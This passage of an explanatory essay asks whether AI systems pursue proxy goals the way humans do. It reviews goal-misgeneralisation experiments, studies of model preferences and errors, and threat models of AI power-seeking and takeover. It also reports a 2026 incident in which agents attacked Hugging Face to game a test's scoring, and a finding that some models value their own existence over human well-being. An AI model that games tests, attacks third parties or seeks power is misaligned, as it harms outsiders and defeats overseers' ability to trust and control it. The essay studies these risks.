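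Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Carlsmith quotes, also object that present systems may only occasionally meet situations very unlike their training. They argue that a superintelligent system would meet them constantly, because of its intelligence and its wider range of options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to avoid such a large jump by increasing a system's abilities only where it has no opportunity to seize power, then testing and training it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on the kinds of task it does in real use.

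This plan depends on developers being willing to wait and on the tests being honest. A reader of Carlsmith's essay also doubted that current training can make a rule part of what a system wants. People find it rewarding to think of themselves as decent, which helps them keep to their principles when nobody is watching. An AI trained mainly on results might treat a rule as an external restriction on its plans, and look for ways around it as it became more capable.

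Carlsmith's argument shows that an AI's motives can differ from ours without leading to disaster, but not that developers can tell in advance which differences are harmless. He says strange motives make a system's behaviour harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such systems once they are more intelligent than people. He would rather use less capable ones, under close supervision, to help find a better way of building their successors.

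## Do trained AI systems behave in new environments as the human case predicts?

People often keep responding to a cue after its meaning has changed, and they can be very resourceful about getting more of it. If training shapes AI systems in a similar way, a system in a new environment should keep its skills but use them for something its developers didn't intend. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from the more ordinary failure in which the system stops doing anything sensible.

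### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained agents (programs that act in an environment) by rewarding them for success in simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

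An agent that ignores the coin will still reach it by chance quite often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Running right is a proxy in the same sense as a taste for sweetness. It always coincided with the reward during training, and it was apparently easier to learn than finding the coin. Langosco and colleagues also draw a comparison with humans, noting that people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

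Placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels made agents much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a related result, in which training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level prepared an agent for coins anywhere. Our ancestors had no equivalent of these levels, because hardly anything they ate was sweet without being nourishing. A developer who knows which cue is misleading can deliberately separate it from the reward, but those cues are much harder to identify when a system learns from a large part of everything people have written.

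In another game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it had. The smallpox vaccinators who kept returning to the same schoolchildren made a similar mistake.

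It is less clear that these agents had goals in the sense of representing an outcome. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as goal-directed if its behaviour is more probable if it is trying to earn some reward than if it has a fixed set of reactions. In their test on a simple grid, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The path of an agent that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of only 0.07. But an agent with the rule "go right, and jump if something is in the way" might also pass this test. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't show whether the agents had learned to search for ways of reaching a goal.

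The researchers did find out more about which proxy the agent had learned. CoinRun levels end in a wall, so "go right" and "go to the wall" normally produce the same behaviour. When they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going in all 114 cases. But a separate part of the system, which guides learning by estimating future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin.

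### Cheese behind a wall

A bundle of heuristics should have several motives, each with its own triggers. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), including shard theory co-founder Alex Turner, looked for such motives in a network that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a small area at the top right. After training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

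The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The distances were from the corner to the cheese, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line.

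Even after the researchers controlled for path length, the network was more likely to go for the cheese when it was nearby in a straight line. Suppose the cheese is twenty steps from the fork in two mazes, but just behind a wall in one and far across the maze in the other. A planner that wanted cheese should treat these mazes alike, because the walk is equally long. Similarly, the Amsterdam office workers' present hunger affected which snack they chose for the following week.

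This is some of the best evidence for a bundle in a trained system, though a defender of the planner model can again reply that the network may estimate path lengths badly and use the straight-line distance as a rough guide. The three distances also left many of its choices unexplained.

Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 grids of numbers about halfway through it tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced those 11 grids with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids often sent the network to a different part of the maze. So the network represents where the cheese is, but that isn't quite the same as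 representing the outcome of reaching it, since an insect that flies towards a light also has to register where the light is.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Nobody can tell a CoinRun agent what to aim for, but people give language models their goals in words. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve such a goal:

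goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would measure several times and take an average. The researchers tested each model's measuring ability separately and calculated how tall its towers would be if it used that ability fully. The score is the fraction of that possible gain over random choice that the model achieves, so a model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has. For example, two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 cm, so a model that could reach 17 cm but averages 16 cm scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

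Most of the eight models fell short. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. When the researchers told another model to "really go for it", its results improved but remained well below what it could have achieved.

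This resembles the gap between people's intentions and their behaviour, but it may have a different cause. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may be balancing the user's goal against the goal of finishing quickly, much as a person saves energy. The experiment can't distinguish this from a failure to follow through, because it tested only goals given in the prompt.

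Some models coped well with disruption. In a harder task, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all their ability, which would be hard for a system following a rigid routine. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out models trained to reason at length because those models often invented the environment's replies. Today's systems may therefore do much better.

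### Are consistent answers evidence of values?

Language models might also have preferences that no prompt gave them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then tried to fit all of a model's choices with a single scale of value. On this scale each outcome has an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, which allows for inconsistent answers:

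P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function that converts a difference into a probability. If *x* is worth one point more than *y* on average and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted the scale better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have real value systems, and that some place more value on their own existence than on human well-being.

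The consistency is striking, but the conclusion about values goes too far. The researchers asked every question in the same format. Lichtenstein and Slovic found their students' inconsistency by asking in two different ways, so a comparable test would have a model price each outcome as well as choose between them. The researchers also reversed the order of the options and combined the answers, which is sensible but makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between the outcomes, even though its answers don't depend on them.

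A more basic problem is that these are statements about imaginary outcomes. A model trained on a lot of text about what people consider good could rank outcomes consistently even if the ranking had no effect on what it does. Gemini 1.5 Pro said it should measure again but didn't. To find out whether a preference guides behaviour, researchers would have to give the model a task in which it could bring about the preferred outcome only by doing worse at its assigned goal.

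### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied models' mistakes instead of their preferences. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. *Bias* is how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

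Imagine three models that each answer a question twice, when the right answer is 10.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 and 15 | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. This was also true among attempts at the same question, even though longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more random than those of smaller models, but that trend was noisy.

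They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, AI would differ from the human pattern of pursuing a misleading proxy for years.

RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure is weak evidence of whether a system pursues goals. It rates a model that hardly ever makes mistakes as highly incoherent if those few mistakes are random, and a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent. A reply below the post, apparently from the research team, accepts that "coherence" was a confusing word for consistency between attempts and that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the main result may come from the questions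 and not from the models, because a long argument can make more of the wrong answers seem plausible than a short one can.

The measure also doesn't distinguish a bundle of heuristics from a planner. A beaver that covers the loudspeaker every time is following a heuristic, but its error is perfectly systematic. Conversely, a model that skilfully pursued one unintended goal in half its attempts and another in the rest would appear to make random errors. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives behind their tasks matched what developers wanted. They worry that as models improve, systematic error would come to dominate where an objective is a poor proxy, which is the situation most like the human case.

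### Agents that pursued the score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and the wider effort to get round the scoring lasted several days.

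These agents' behaviour is the closest match so far to the human pattern. A good score normally goes with doing the task properly, but when it didn't, the agents put long, flexible effort into the score. The Efe smokers who spent a day getting tobacco similarly combined a poor aim with a capable plan. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, only ran in one direction.

The incident doesn't show where the aim came from. The agents may have learned during training to value high scores, or they may have concluded from the situation that passing was their job, as a student might cheat in an exam without caring about exams in general. The evidence is also limited because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and because METR had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

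### Can a bundle of heuristics be dangerous?

Many researchers worry that a highly capable AI with the wrong goal would seek power, because power and resources help with almost any goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that an AI would be safer if it were only a bundle of heuristics, with no single goal driving it to seek power.

Their first reason is that a bundle can learn to plan, as the child does in shard theory's juice example. Planning is useful in so many situations that they expect any AI with broadly superhuman abilities to be able to plan, even if its training only reinforces successful actions.

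Their second reason applies even if the system can't plan. Training keeps heuristics because they are useful, and gaining control of resources is often useful, so a system could acquire a tendency to gain power without representing any reason for it. As a possible human example, they suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that learned heuristics might explain this in some cases. Squirrels storing nuts is a milder example.

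This shows that heuristics can be dangerous, but not how likely the danger is. A squirrel's hoarding depends on familiar cues and doesn't lead it to seek control of larger food supplies, such as a supermarket's. An AI system trying to seize power over people would probably face obstacles it had never met in training, where a heuristic without planning is least reliable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems relying on heuristics may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking, but they also cite a mathematical result that seeking power is the best policy for most possible rewards. That result is about ideal behaviour, so it doesn't directly predict which heuristics training will produce.

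They also consider whether a moderate amount of power might serve most goals as well as an extreme amount. This depends partly on whether the goal has a limit. Someone who wants to have fun tonight has little use for extreme power, but a system that wants to maximise pleasure everywhere could always use more resources. Many human drives have natural limits. For example, a meal ends hunger for a few hours. AI systems needn't have similar limits, so the fact that most people don't try to take over the world is only weak reassurance that AI systems won't.

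The human evidence suggests that the more serious danger comes from a system that combines a crude learned motive, which sets the aim, with a capable planner, which works out how to achieve it. Such a system could do harm without a single coherent goal covering everything it did, if one motive stayed active for long enough.

### Experiments that nobody could do on people

Researchers can test a trained system in ways they can't test a person. They can run the same model on the same problem 30 times without it remembering earlier attempts. They can retrain it with the coin moved in 2 percent of the levels, or change one number inside it and watch where it goes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour.

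Where such a test is possible, the human case adds nothing to the result. To find out whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, researchers can move the coin and see where the agent goes. Human and animal research is more useful for suggesting tests. For instance, researchers could adapt outcome devaluation to language models by letting a model start a long task, telling it that the user no longer needs the result, and seeing whether it stops. They could also add a cue that carries no information about the outcome and check whether the model's plan changes.

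*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that as systems become more capable, success in behavioural tests becomes a weaker sign of good goals, because a system with different goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals. Looking inside the system could help, as it did with the maze network. But Mini and colleagues could see where the cheese was and search for values inside the network that changed with its position, whereas an unintended goal in a language model may be one that nobody has thought to look for.
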